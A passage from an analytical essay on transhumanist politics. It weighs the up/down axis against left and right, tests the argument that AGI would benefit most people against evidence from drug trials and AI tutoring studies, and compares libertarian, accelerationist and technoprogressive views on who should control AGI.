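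The accelerationists regard this division as real. They call people who worry about existential risk "doomers", according to Alexander Thomas (2025) in *Up/Down Politics and Techno-Human Relations*. The investor Marc Andreessen, who identifies with the movement, listed existential risk among the enemies of progress, alongside sustainability and the precautionary principle.

Fuller's version explains this dispute better, since the institute is clearly precautionary about superintelligence. But the same people can be proactionary about gene therapy or nuclear power, where a mistake would do less harm and be easier to correct. A person's attitude to risk may depend on the technology, which would make it hard to base a political camp on a single attitude.

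### Three hard cases

James Hughes is a social democrat who wants science to defeat ageing and enhance human abilities. He and the free-market Extropians could belong to one movement because they were on the same side of the division over technology. Both wanted enhancement to be legal and had opponents who wanted to forbid it. But they disagreed about who should pay for it, which only the division between left and right explains.

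Hughes's survey of the movement, IEET's *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0*, sorts his fellow transhumanists by their ordinary politics, including libertarians, neo-Nazis and radical democrats. He argued that a broader democratic version of transhumanism would have a better chance of winning a mass following. All three groups are "Up", so a voter who knew only that a candidate was "Up" would not know whether the candidate wanted to abolish taxes, abolish elections or extend democracy.

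Steve Bannon and Elon Musk are both on the American right and supported Donald Trump. In January 2025 Bannon attacked the technology magnates as "techno-feudalists" who see an ordinary person as "just a digital serf". A political division over technology, rather than between left and right, helps explain the quarrel. Musk wants to spread life to other planets and has called humanity a "biological bootloader", a small program that starts a larger one. Bannon objects that people with such views do not care about the human being.

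Still, Bannon speaks for people rather than the planet, so he is not a Down-winger in Zimmer's sense and fits better among Fuller's traditionalists. His complaint about serfs and lords is also about who has power over whom, which people argued about long before computers. The left-right axis better explains why he and Musk were ever allies. Zimmer thinks the magnates backed Trump because Trump lacked the interest or competence to rein them in, not because they had moved to the right. But wanting to keep government from restraining business is a familiar reason for supporting the right.

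The hardest case for the new axis is a technology enthusiast who wants superintelligence delayed. A doctor, for example, might support gene therapy and nuclear power and hope for superintelligence one day, but want it held back for twenty years. Her place on the axis explains why she looks forward to superintelligence at all, and why she would argue with a Green who wanted less technology in general. It does not predict how she would vote on the delay, because an accelerationist with the same hopes would have the same place on the axis and vote against the delay.

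A transhumanist's vote on whether to delay artificial general intelligence depends mostly on how likely she thinks people are to lose control of it. A socialist and a libertarian could both think this likely, so the left-right axis doesn't reveal how she would vote. Left and right matter more when she has to say how the delay would work, such as whether governments should license large computing centres or whether taxpayers should compensate AI companies for lost profits.

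Zimmer quotes an early statement by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky that humanity's "sole responsibility" is to produce something smarter than itself. Yudkowsky later became one of the best-known opponents of building superintelligence soon. His practical politics reversed because he changed his mind about the danger, but he did not have to give up the hope that made him an up-winger.

### Whether technology can settle political ends

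In *The Age of Transhumanist Politics Has Begun* (2015), the political scientist Roland Benedikter told Siepmann and McIntosh that technology is not neutral ground, even though conservatives and liberals both tend to like it. He said that transhumanism has a definite idea of where humanity should go, and that it may be a more radical ideology than left or right because it would change the human body as well as society. He expected it to challenge both sides' traditional ideas. But he also said that inequality, including unequal access to enhancements, would be a central problem, which raises Bobbio's question about equality again.

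Benedikter estimated that the American Transhumanist Party could eventually attract up to 15–20% of the popular vote, but it has come nowhere near that. His comparison with the American Green Party, which wins little itself but influences some Democrats, was more realistic.

Thomas argues that the old questions return because technology can help people achieve their goals but does not determine which goals they should pursue. Tegmark defines intelligence as the ability to accomplish complex goals, and a machine could meet that definition equally well by curing malaria or running a police state. People who expect greater intelligence to solve politics have therefore left out the choice of goals. Thomas adds that this omission helps those who already hold power, because they can choose the goals while everyone else waits for the technology.

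Suppose an AGI designed a free, plentiful pill that let everyone live to 200. People would still have to decide when pensions should start, whether a judge with a lifetime appointment should sit for 150 years, and how long a family should be able to hold a fortune before inheritance tax is due. The left and right would probably answer the last question fairly predictably.

Thomas's argument is stronger against FM-2030 than against Zimmer, who never says that a second axis would settle questions of justice. Thomas accepts that up and down may be useful alongside other political distinctions. He is less convincing when he says it is no surprise that the authoritarian right has embraced up-wing ideas. He also mentions Haldane, Bernal and Hughes, who combined similar hopes with socialism or social democracy, so the ideas do not lead to the right by themselves.

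The best reply to Thomas is the sound part of Stolyarov's theory, that conflicts caused only by scarcity or incapacity shrink when the cause does. Three sisters who argue about which of them should give up work to look after a father with dementia may have no deep disagreement about justice, only too little time to care for him. A cure would end the argument without anyone having to win it, and a society with fewer such arguments would be kinder.

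Poverty is a larger example. If everyone's real income rose tenfold, a person on $20,000 a year would have $200,000, and a person on $2 million would have $20 million. People on the left who care mainly about hardship would have much less to complain about, and FM-2030 would have been largely right that abundance could achieve what redistribution is meant to achieve. But those who care about the gap itself would see that the richer person still had a hundred times the poorer one's income, and could still spend more on newspapers, lawyers and election campaigns.

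The history of nitrates supports both Thomas and his critics. In 1879 Chile went to war with Bolivia and Peru over a desert full of nitrates, which the world needed for fertiliser and explosives. In the early twentieth century chemists learned to make substitutes using nitrogen from the air, and the deposits lost most of their value, so nobody would fight that war for nitrates today. But Bolivia lost its coastline in the war, and in 2013 it took Chile to the International Court of Justice to try to regain access to the sea.

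## The argument that AGI would improve life for most people

FM-2030 expected robots and fusion power to bring abundance but had little to say about who would invent them. Later writers answer that AGI would do the inventing. Their case comes to five premises and a conclusion:

1. Ageing, disease, poverty and drudgery are largely technical problems.
2. A shortage of intelligence is the main thing holding back progress on them.
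3. AGI would supply that intelligence cheaply.
4. The gains would reach most people.
5. People can keep the risks acceptable.

Therefore, public policy should help to bring AGI about.

The fifth premise concerns a separate issue, danger. Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* discusses the risks of the same systems whose benefits he praised in an earlier essay.

### Who makes the argument

The American inventor Ray Kurzweil gave the argument its best-known form in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He holds that information technologies improve exponentially, and that medicine is becoming one of them now that biologists can read and edit genes. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he repeated his forecasts of human-level AI by 2029 and a singularity by 2045. He expects tests on simulated bodies to replace much of the slow testing on patients. He also expects the benefits to spread, because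 new technologies, such as mobile phones, tend to be expensive and work poorly at first, then become cheap as they improve. Transhumanists usually consider Kurzweil one of them, though he describes the aim as going beyond biology while remaining human.

Ben Goertzel, who calls himself a transhumanist, makes the broadest claim for premise 4. In *A Cosmist Manifesto* (2010), he predicted that technology would reduce scarcity until wealth, growth and new experience were available to every mind that wanted them. He has also used AI to study the genes of unusually long-lived fruit flies, because he thinks ageing involves too many interacting genes for people to understand unaided.

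In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Nick Bostrom assumes that humanity has developed superintelligence safely and shared the results fairly, and asks what would then make life worth living. The book is therefore relevant to whether a world without disease would be as good as people expect, but it gives no evidence that AGI would cure diseases.

The most careful version of this argument is Dario Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Amodei runs the AI company Anthropic, so he has a commercial interest in the subject, and he admits that companies praising AI can sound like propagandists. His "biological freedom", under which people would control their own weight, appearance and reproduction, is close to the morphological freedom that transhumanists defend, though he does not present himself as a transhumanist. He complains that people who discuss radical futures put others off with talk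 of uploaded minds and space travel, and he avoids the term AGI, which he finds imprecise and full of hype.

Amodei uses the term "powerful AI" instead of AGI. He means a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, able to work alone for weeks, and running in millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. A million copies at ten times human speed would do the work of ten million people, roughly the number of full-time researchers in the world. He thought such a system could arrive as early as 2026. Today's best models meet only part of this description.

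The table gives his guesses, as he calls them, for the five to ten years after powerful AI arrives.

| Subject | What Amodei thinks possible | Obstacles he names |
|---|---|---|
| Infectious disease | Prevention or treatment of nearly all natural infections | Poverty; fast-evolving strains |
| Cancer | 95% fewer cases and deaths, or better | Cancers vary and adapt |
| Alzheimer's disease | Prevention, perhaps by simple means | Existing damage may be hard to reverse |
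| Mental illness | Cures for most conditions | Some involve the brain's structure |
| Ageing | A lifespan of about 150 years | No reliable measure of how fast people age |
| Poor countries | Growth of 20% a year, as a "dream scenario" | Corruption, weak institutions and automation |

### Where intelligence is the bottleneck

Amodei asks how much faster each field would move if it had more intelligence and nothing else. He reasons that extra intelligence helps little when something else is scarce, just as hiring another pilot doesn't help an air force with no spare planes. He thinks particle physics would not speed up much, because physicists already have more theories than they can test, and a superintelligence would still need a bigger accelerator. Experiments also take time, some systems are too chaotic to predict, and laws and habits change slowly. He therefore accepts premise 2 only for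 some fields, and he rejects the idea of a singularity that transforms the world within days.

He thinks biology is one of the fields where intelligence would help most. By his estimate, more than half of progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool such as gene editing or genome sequencing. The same few researchers often make these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many of the discoveries could also have been made earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool. If powerful AI made such discoveries ten times as often, medicine would get 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10.

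The CRISPR example is weaker than it looks, because researchers spent part of those 25 years on experiments to find out what the bacterial system did. A cleverer biologist would have chosen better experiments but would still have had to wait for the bacteria to grow. If a project needs ten experiments in a row and each takes six months, it lasts five years however clever the team is. An AI that needed only four experiments to get the same answer would cut this to two years, a large but limited gain.

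Mathematics gives premises 2 and 3 their best support. The Riemann hypothesis, stated by Bernhard Riemann in 1859, went unproved for 167 years because mathematicians lacked the right ideas, rather than equipment, money or legal permission. In November 2026, a proof made with AI supplied those ideas. Proof-checking software also helps, because it can test every step of a suitably written proof. When Thomas Hales submitted a proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, in 1998, the referees worked for years and could say only that they were 99% certain. Hales's team finished a computer-checked version in 2014. When a computer can check an AI's work, the AI can make thousands of bad attempts, since each one uses only computing time.

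Medicine has no equivalent of the software that checks mathematical proofs. Moderna settled the design of its COVID-19 vaccine in January 2020, within days of seeing the virus's genome, and American regulators authorised it that December. Instant design would have saved only those few days. Testing and manufacture took up the rest of the year, even though governments were paying to speed them up in an emergency.

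Rentosertib is among the best-tested drugs AI has helped design. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs and often kills within a few years. The company Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the target protein and the molecule, and had a candidate drug in about 18 months. In a trial published in *Nature Medicine* in June 2025, doctors in China randomly assigned 71 patients to one of three dosing schedules or a placebo for 12 weeks. The 18 patients who took 60 milligrams once a day could force out an average of 98 millilitres more air in one breath than before, while the average for the 17 on the placebo fell by 20 millilitres.

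This is encouraging, but the groups were small and the trial was mainly a test of safety. Twelve weeks is also too short to show whether anyone lived longer. AI had shortened the search for a molecule, which already took less time than testing one in patients. More than four years after Insilico picked the molecule, the large trials that regulators usually require still lay ahead.

The wider record is similar. Jayatunga and colleagues reviewed AI-discovered drugs in 2024 and found that 80–90% passed the first phase of trials, which mainly tests safety, a much higher rate than for the industry as a whole. About 40% passed the second phase, which looks for signs that a drug works, and this was close to the usual rate. The sample was small and the AI used is now old. Still, these systems seem to have been better at designing safe molecules than at predicting which ones would treat a disease,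 which depends on facts about human bodies that nobody had yet collected.

Amodei replies that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. The statistics support him, because stronger drugs can be tested on fewer patients. To detect a difference between two groups reliably, researchers need roughly 16/*d*² patients in each, where *d* is the size of the effect in standard deviations (a measure of how much patients vary). A trial needs about 400 patients in each group for a weak drug with an effect of 0.2, but only 25 for a strong one with an effect of 0.8. If AI found much better drugs, trials could be far smaller and cheaper.

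Smaller trials are not always shorter, though, and for ageing the wait is the main difficulty. The proposed TAME trial would give metformin, a cheap diabetes drug used for decades, to people aged 65 to 79 to see whether it delays the diseases of old age. Its designers already had the drug, but they wanted 3,000 people and about six years, and they spent many years looking for the money. Amodei thinks the most important missing tool is a reliable biological measure of ageing, which would let researchers judge a treatment in months. He admits that people might double the human lifespan within his ten years and not yet know it.

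Amodei's forecast of a 150-year lifespan also rests on a doubtful comparison. He notes that life expectancy rose from about 40 to 75 in the twentieth century and says a second doubling would be "on trend". Most of the early gain came from saving children. In a population where four in ten die as babies and the rest live to 70, life expectancy is 42. If every baby survives, it rises to 70, even though adults live no longer than before. Rich countries have little of that kind of gain left to make. Olshansky and colleagues found in 2024 that life expectancy in the world's longest-lived populations had risen by only about six and a half years since 1990. Amodei concedes that slowing ageing would need different methods, but he still relies on the trend.

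Kurzweil's simulated patients would avoid most of these delays if they worked. A simulation accurate enough to replace a trial would have to predict side effects that nobody had seen before, and researchers would have to check it against real patients before trusting it. Once checked, it might make later drugs of the same kind much quicker to test than the first.

Cancer shows a different limit to premise 2. Amodei points out that cancer death rates have fallen by about 2% a year for decades. After a century at that pace, 13% of the original rate would remain, and reaching his 95% reduction would take nearly 150 years. He therefore needs AI to do more than speed up the existing trend. Part of the fall came from people giving up smoking. Scientists had shown by the 1950s that smoking caused lung cancer, but governments took decades to tax cigarettes heavily and ban smoking indoors, more because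 of tobacco companies and habit than a lack of intelligence.

### Getting the benefits to people

Doctors have been able to cure most tuberculosis since the 1950s, yet it still kills more than a million people a year, mainly in poor countries. This casts doubt on premise 4, and also on premise 1, since the technical problem is mostly solved. But better technology can make up for weak institutions. Treatment takes months, and patients who feel better or cannot reach a clinic often stop early. A single-pill cure would require far less of the health service. Amodei similarly argues that a single-dose malaria vaccine would be much easier to deliver than repeated treatment.

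He is less sure that the benefits will be widely shared than that they can be created. He estimates that perhaps half of the health gains could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years, with a great deal of effort from governments and charities. The distribution of COVID-19 vaccines gives reason for caution, since more than half of the world's people had received a dose by the end of 2021, but only about one in twelve people in low-income countries had.

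His hopes for economic growth depend on even more things going right. Income per person in sub-Saharan Africa is about $2,000 a year. If it grew 20% a year, it would reach about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten, so the region would approach China's present level only near the end of his five-to-ten-year range. The fast-growing East Asian economies he cites grew about 10% a year. How governments and owners of AGI divided the gains would matter as much as their size.

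AI tutors are an early test of whether a cheap, capable system helps most of the people who could use it. Good human tutoring raises results by about a third of a standard deviation but often costs several thousand dollars per pupil each year. AI tutors may already match it under controlled conditions. *StudentBench* (2026) randomly assigned students to AI tutoring, human tutoring or unrelated videos before they answered questions from the GRE, an American graduate admissions test. The AI and human tutors produced equivalent gains.

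Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial in a harder setting, ordinary classrooms, with 1,763 pupils at 12 schools in Sierra Leone. The researchers randomly chose half of 48 mathematics classes to use Google's Gemini in half of their lessons for eight weeks. Teachers planned the lessons and led the discussions, pupils shared a device in pairs, and Gemini mostly asked guiding questions. An outside organisation wrote and ran the tests. Pupils in the Gemini classes gained 0.26 standard deviations more than the others, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the class to the 60th percentile, though the true effect could plausibly be from 0.03 to 0.49.

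Stronger pupils gained the most. By the trial's estimates, a pupil who started one standard deviation above average gained about 0.45, and one who started the same distance below gained about 0.06. Both benefited, but the gap between them widened. Google and Fab AI call this a common pattern in educational technology and do not expect better AI to correct it on its own.

*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) followed pupils who were behind in mathematics at 18 middle schools in Tennessee for two years. In their daily catch-up sessions, some used the Khan Academy website with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, which gave hints instead of answers, and others had the usual teaching. Scores rose by only 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year, about what earlier research would predict for Khan Academy without AI.

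The likely reason is that pupils seldom asked for help. Nearly all of them tried Khanmigo, but the typical pupil sent it no messages on two-thirds of practice days. Only about one message in seven contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. At $15 a pupil per year, the programme may still be good value, and it supports premise 3 on cost. It also shows that struggling pupils can have easy access to a patient, nearly free tutor for two years and leave it mostly unused.

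The worst result came from the University of Maryland, where Liu, Sweet and colleagues studied 30 instructors and 2,379 students in autumn 2025 for *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*. Half of the instructors, chosen at random, added an AI assistant to their course websites. Among sections of the same course, final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower with the assistant, and recorded participation in online activities was 0.90 standard deviations lower. Across all courses, grades were an estimated 0.29 standard deviations lower, though this estimate was less certain. The drop in grades was more than twice as large for students who were the first in their families to attend college as for other students.

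These figures are hard to take at face value. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, pointed out that only about 15% of the students offered the assistant ever used it, and that many of those used it only once. If it had harmed only its users, their grades would have had to fall by about two and a half standard deviations to produce an average fall of 0.37 among all students offered it. That would take an average student almost to the bottom of the class. Either the assistant changed courses in some way that also affected non-users, or something other than the assistant caused much of the fall. The trial also provides little evidence about tutoring, because only two instructors ended the term with the assistant set to guide students towards answers.

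A larger trial points the other way. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) covered 7,200 students, mostly in applied subjects such as statistics. Instructors designed AI tools for their own courses, and the researchers randomly chose which classes would get them immediately and which a term later. Scores in supervised exams, where students could not use AI, rose by 0.26 standard deviations when the researchers compared classes and 0.32 when they compared students. The researchers decided to exclude exams in which students could cheat with AI only after the trial had begun, but the decision was sensible.

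The best results came where teachers had planned how students would use the AI, but planning does not fully explain the results, since Tennessee also had supervised sessions. The evidence on who benefits is also mixed. *Verified, not generated* (2026), a British study of economics students who received AI study materials checked by a teaching assistant, found that the gains were concentrated among the weakest students, perhaps because they never had to ask the AI anything. The study was not randomised, so it is weaker evidence than the trial in Sierra Leone.

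These trials don't show what an AGI tutor would achieve. The Maryland assistant used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and most of the tools responded only when students asked for help. An AGI might detect that a child was bored or pretending to understand, and act on it. Tutoring may also be an unfairly hard test of premise 4, because learning, unlike vaccination, requires effort from the person it benefits. But the trials do count against any argument that most people will benefit from a system just because it is capable and cheap, since schools had such systems in every trial and the benefits ranged from substantial to none.

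### Measuring a better life

The argument also depends on people being able to recognise an improvement in the human condition, but they have no agreed way to measure one. The United Nations' Human Development Index combines life expectancy, schooling and income, but a devout person might care more about faith, and a conservationist about wild places. Counting how many people benefit is also a choice of measure. If nine people each gain a year of life and a tenth loses twenty, most are better off, but the group has lost eleven years in total.

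Transhumanists can reply that a longer healthy life is useful under most conceptions of a good life. A monk and a mountaineer disagree about how to live, but a fatal illness at 40 would keep both from living as they chose. People can count the end of malaria as progress without a complete theory of the good. This reply is strong for treatments that cure a disease and change little else. But AGI would change work, education and power as well as medicine, so people would have to weigh the cures against whatever they lost.

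The reply is also weaker for very long lives. In a 2013 Pew Research Center survey, 56% of American adults said they would not want treatment that let them live to at least 120. The median ideal lifespan among all respondents was 90, about eleven years above the average lifespan at the time. Some may have imagined decades of frailty, which is not what transhumanists propose. But the philosopher Bernard Williams argued in 1973 that even a healthy person who lived forever would eventually run out of reasons to go on. Transhumanists answer that nobody would have to take the treatment, and this seems right as far as the individual's own life is concerned.

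In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom raises a harder worry than the familiar one that machines might take people's jobs. Many people would happily spend the free time on sport, children or study, but those activities could lose their practical point too. If a pill gives the same fitness as running, and a machine looks after a child better than her parents can, then people no longer need to run or raise children themselves. Bostrom is still fairly hopeful, because he thinks pleasure, rich experience, activities done for their own sake and purposes people set for themselves could fill a good life.

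Amodei is less worried about people losing a sense of meaning. He spends time on video games and cycling, doesn't mind that other people are better at both, and thinks meaning comes mostly from relationships. His answer suits a cyclist who enjoys the climb better than a nurse who loves her job because her patients need her. If a machine took over their care, she could still visit them, but they would no longer need her in the same way. She might accept that if more of them recovered. Amodei finds the question of meaning easier than the economic question of how people would live once their labour had little value.

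### From benefits to public support

Even if all five premises were true, governments might have better ways to spend their money. Amodei thinks strong market forces probably make the basic development of AI and many of its benefits inevitable, which is one reason he talks more about risks. If he is right, public money would have little effect on whether AGI arrived, but it could have more effect on what researchers used it for and who could afford the results.

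Narrower systems might also provide some of the benefits. AlphaFold only predicts the shapes of proteins, yet it won its creators a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Amodei treats it as a sign of what general systems could do, but it is equally a sign of what biologists can do without them. He argues that a system which only analyses data leaves the rest of research as slow as before, whereas powerful AI would act as a "virtual biologist" and run the experiments too. That is a good reason to expect more from AGI than from AlphaFold, though how much more depends on which steps would still be slow.

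Governments can already work on those steps by funding trials like TAME, looking for a reliable measure of ageing, and getting tuberculosis drugs to people who need them. This would save lives even without AGI, and would help any discoveries AGI made reach patients sooner.

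## Who should control AGI: markets, public authorities or nobody

Transhumanists who agree that AGI could cure diseases and end poverty still disagree about who should own it, who should decide what it does and who should be able to use it. Ownership does not always bring control. If a government fund held non-voting shares in an AI company, the public would get some of the profits but no say in the company's decisions. A regulator can also exercise control without owning a company, for example by setting a private electricity company's prices and making it serve every household.

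Libertarians would leave most decisions about AGI to markets. Technoprogressives want elected governments to make many of them, and anarchists don't want companies or states to control AGI at all. The camps therefore divide roughly along left-right lines, although they all want technology to overcome human limits. James Hughes described a similar pattern in the wider public in *Technopolitics is Not Beyond Left and Right After All* (2020), where he wrote that attitudes to science and technology were aligning closely with attitudes to secularism, sexuality, race and nationalism.

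### Self-ownership and the Extropian Principles

The libertarian case starts from self-ownership, the idea that people have the same authority over their bodies and labour that owners have over their property. If a woman owns her body, she may take a drug that improves her memory, and a chemist may sell it to her, even if others disapprove. Libertarian transhumanists can apply the same reasoning to AGI. Engineers own their labour and investors own their money, so if they agree to build an AGI on computers they have paid for, they need nobody's permission and the AGI belongs to them.

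Max More made this outlook part of a wider philosophy in the Extropian Principles, first published in 1990 and often revised. An early version listed five principles: boundless expansion, self-transformation, dynamic optimism, intelligent technology and spontaneous order. More later added self-direction, meaning independent thinking and responsibility for one's own choices. Thomas names FM-2030 as a significant influence on More, though More relied on individuals and markets rather than the communal ownership FM-2030 favoured.

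The principles describe an attitude to life and do not settle who should own an AGI, though spontaneous order favours many competing developers over one public project. Hayek argued that a central planner can never gather all the scattered knowledge that people use when they buy and sell, and the same may be true of research. In 1982 Japan's government began a ten-year project to build a new generation of computers based on logic programming, in which a program draws conclusions from explicit rules. Today's AI came mostly from neural networks, which few researchers thought promising at the time. If all countries had put their whole AI budgets into one plan that year, they might well have chosen the wrong one. But the people who kept working on neural networks depended heavily on universities and public grants, so the example is a better argument for variety than for markets.

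Self-ownership is a weaker basis for a right to build AGI than for a right to take a memory drug. The drug mainly endangers the person who takes it, whereas an AGI that escaped control would endanger people who had never agreed to the risk. Robert Nozick, a leading libertarian defender of the minimal state, accepted in 1974 that people may forbid an activity that is too risky to others if they compensate anyone the ban puts at a disadvantage. A consistent libertarian could therefore accept some limits on AGI, but would need a way to decide which ones.

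### The proactionary principle and a halt on data centres

Max More proposed the proactionary principle in 2004 as a way to make such decisions. Its 2005 version has ten components. A suitable test case for them is a bill from Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, two left-wing members of the US Congress, which would halt construction of AI data centres.

| Component | Requirement | Applied to the halt |
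|---|---|---|
| Freedom to innovate | Those who want a restriction must prove the need for it | Supporters of the halt must make their case; companies need not first prove that AI is safe |
| Objectivity | Rely on science and an explicit method of forecasting | Publish estimates of the danger and explain how experts reached them |
| Comprehensiveness | Compare all reasonable options and count lost benefits | Compare the halt with safety tests and with no new rule; estimate the cost of slower medical research |
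| Openness | Consider everyone affected | Hear from nearby residents and patients as well as companies |
| Simplicity | Use methods no more complex than necessary | Avoid forecasts that legislators cannot follow |
| Triage | Deal with proven harms before hypothetical ones | Deal with air pollution before a possible loss of control |
| Symmetrical treatment | Treat technological and natural risks alike | Count a death from cancer the same as a death caused by AI |
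| Proportionality | Restrict only when harm is both serious and reasonably likely, and then no more than necessary | Ask whether a limit on only the largest sites would be enough |
| Prioritisation | Favour action against immediate, more certain and irreversible harms | Give extinction more weight because it is irreversible, but less because it is uncertain |
| Renewal | Set a trigger for reconsidering the decision | Review the halt after, say, two years |

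Whether a halt to AGI development was justified would probably depend on proportionality, but judging that would require estimating the probability of human extinction far more precisely than anyone can. Suppose a two-year halt delayed treatments that would have saved 100,000 lives a year, so that 200,000 more people died. The halt would be proportionate if it also lowered the chance of extinction by 0.01 percentage points, which would save an average of 800,000 of the 8 billion people now alive, but not if it lowered the chance by only 0.001 points, which would save 80,000.

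How much the precautionary principle would restrict AI depends on which version is applied. A weaker version, in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, requires only cost-effective measures. A legislator who applied it to AI could not refuse to act just because experts disagree, but she could choose something cheaper than a halt, such as testing models before release. Under the stronger version, in the 1998 Wingspread Statement by a group of scientists and activists, companies would have to stop building AI systems until they had shown that the systems would be safe, which might take decades.

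David Wood of London Futurists objected to the precautionary principle in general because trying to avoid all risks creates other risks. Wood (2015), in *Transpolitica Manifesto*, therefore preferred the proactionary principle. His objection is a good one against the stronger version of the precautionary principle, which requires proof that every choice is safe. Under that version, a legislator could not approve building AGI, but could not approve a halt either, because patients might die while waiting for treatments that AI would have found.

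The two principles would often give the same result when the evidence is good. A regulator who knew that a drug killed one patient in ten would restrict it under either. They differ most when the evidence is poor. Nobody can yet prove that AGI would be safe or that it would be catastrophic, so whichever side has the burden of proof is likely to lose. Max More puts that burden on the people who want restrictions, and he has argued against calls to pause AI.

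### Andreessen and effective accelerationism

Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI companies, published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* in October 2023. Much of it would have been familiar to the Extropians. He relies on Hayek's account of markets and includes Ray Kurzweil among his heroes. He writes that any slowing of AI will cost lives, and that allowing deaths that AI could have prevented is "a form of murder".

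Andreessen shares the proactionary concern for lost benefits but leaves out most of the procedure and treats the outcome as known in advance. Max More wanted decision-makers to forecast harms as well as benefits in a structured way, hear from everyone affected, and conduct a later review. If a company released a medical AI that saved 10,000 patients and killed 20,000 others through bad advice, a regulator who followed More would have to count both the patients saved and those killed.

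Andreessen also drops the most distinctive transhumanist idea, Max More's view that people should change their nature. He says he is not a utopian and follows the economist Thomas Sowell's "constrained vision", in which human nature is flawed and people have to work within its limits.

Effective accelerationism departs from transhumanism in a different way. The physicist Guillaume Verdon, who helped start the movement under the name Beff Jezos, called his chip company Extropic, which recalls More's Extropian movement. In their early statements, he and his allies argued from thermodynamics that life and civilisation tend to capture and use ever more energy, that markets and AI continue this process, and that people should help it along. They also said that, unlike transhumanists, they had no special loyalty to biological life. They value the growth of intelligence whether or not any present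 human shares in it, while the Extropians cared above all about what individuals could become.

Even if the universe favours systems that use more energy, it does not follow that people should build them, since a forest fire releases energy much faster than a forest. The accelerationists have a stronger argument about concentrated power. They fear that safety rules would leave a few large companies and governments in charge of AI, and Andreessen likewise names monopolies and cartels among his enemies. The fear is reasonable, because large companies can usually afford to comply with complicated rules more easily than small ones. Many accelerationists want developers to publish their models so that anyone can run them.

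### Hughes's technoprogressive programme

Hughes set out the social-democratic alternative in *Citizen Cyborg* (2004), which is mainly about biotechnology. He argued that democratic governments should regulate enhancements for safety and make them available to everyone through public health care. He opposed both conservatives who would forbid enhancement and libertarians who would leave it to the market.

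In *Technocentrism, Technophilia, and Technophobia* (2005), the critical theorist Dale Carrico added that the people affected by new technologies should fairly share the costs and risks as well as the benefits. He later turned against democratic transhumanism. In a passage quoted in *James Hughes Flogs for Robot Cult*, Hughes contrasted the technoprogressive view with that of "bourgeois" futurists, who expect technology to end scarcity without any public policy.

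AGI has since moved to the centre of the programme. Hughes, who directs a small think tank called the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), spoke at a London conference of about 140 people in September 2026. The published address, *Technoprogressivism as 21st-Century Social Democracy* (Hughes 2026), describes technical knowledge as the product of centuries of collective labour and concludes that its fruits belong to "the 99%". IEET's *The Technoprogressive Agenda After Fascism*, which Hughes wrote after the 2024 American election, applies this to AI. It argues that because companies built large language models on the work of billions of people, those people deserve a say in how the models work and a share of the profits.

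A libertarian could answer that every invention draws on earlier knowledge, and that the public doesn't own every bridge just because bridges depend on Newton's mechanics. Hughes has a better case with language models, because the companies used people's actual writing and not just ideas that had long been free to use. Even so, contributing to something is a better reason for a share of the profits than for control. It is also an awkward reason for national ownership, because if the American government took over a model trained on text from all over the world, the Indian and Nigerian writers who contributed to it would own none of it.

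Hughes defends his position against two opponents. He rejects "market accelerationism", by which he means the belief that technology developed for profit will correct its own mistakes and benefit everyone. Without regulation and popular pressure, he argues, innovation concentrates power, increases inequality and may cause catastrophes. He thinks the result in Silicon Valley has been a politics he calls "technofascism". That label fits Andreessen's manifesto badly, since Andreessen also condemns authoritarianism, but Hughes's economic argument doesn't depend on the label.

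He also opposes technophobia on the left, which he considers a recent exception in a tradition that mostly welcomed science. He thinks it is bad strategy too, because if billionaires promise longer lives and plentiful energy while the left offers lower consumption, voters who want a better future will have only the billionaires' side to choose.

This leaves technoprogressives in a difficult position on particular bills. On the *Technoprogressive Hub Podcast* in April 2026, Hughes and his co-hosts discussed the bill to halt data centres. They called opposition to AI "Luddite" but said they might have to accept some of it, because anger at AI and its owners was the most likely way to get the left to support safety rules. It is far from certain that they could then persuade the same voters to back a public AGI project.

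Hughes organises his policies as a "Technoprogressive Stack", a pyramid of four tiers with computing infrastructure at the bottom and individual self-determination at the top. Each tier supports the ones above it. In *IEET News*, Hughes (2026) says the address covered the fight against technofascism and four policies, which fit the order of the pyramid. He does not assign the policies to tiers there, so the match in the table is likely rather than certain, especially for the middle two.

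| Tier | Policy | What Hughes and IEET propose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (bottom): computing infrastructure | AGI as a public utility | Experiments with public ownership or utility rules for the most powerful models |
| 2 | Universal basic income | A small payment that grows over time |
| 3 | Longevity Dividend | Public money for treatments that slow ageing, which universal health care would provide |
| 4 (top): self-determination | Rights to bodily autonomy | Reproductive rights, drug-law reform and access to enhancement |

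The order makes sense because a legal right to use an anti-ageing treatment is worth little to someone who can't afford it, and a government can pay for the treatment more easily if the public receives some of the wealth that AGI creates. In a talk earlier in the year, Hughes also called for "universal basic compute" to widen access to AI (IEET, 2026). If each citizen had a monthly allowance of computing time, a nurse could use a powerful model to plan a small business without paying for a subscription.

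An AGI "public utility" could be privately or publicly owned. If it were a regulated private service, officials might set its price while the company still decided what to train next. If the government owned the laboratory, ministers or an independent board would make that decision. Both arrangements could make access cheap, but they differ in who could stop a dangerous experiment.

Hughes's collaborator Matteo Rossi MacDermant gives the left a reason to decide early who should control AGI. *Anti-Social Labor and The Fight for Technoprogressive Futures* (2026) argues that technology embodies the labour of society as a whole, and that its owners dream of no longer depending on that labour. AGI that did nearly all the work would end that dependence. Dockworkers can win higher pay today because a strike leaves ships unloaded, but a strike at a port run by machines would cost the owners nothing.

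### Goertzel, Wood and the anarchists

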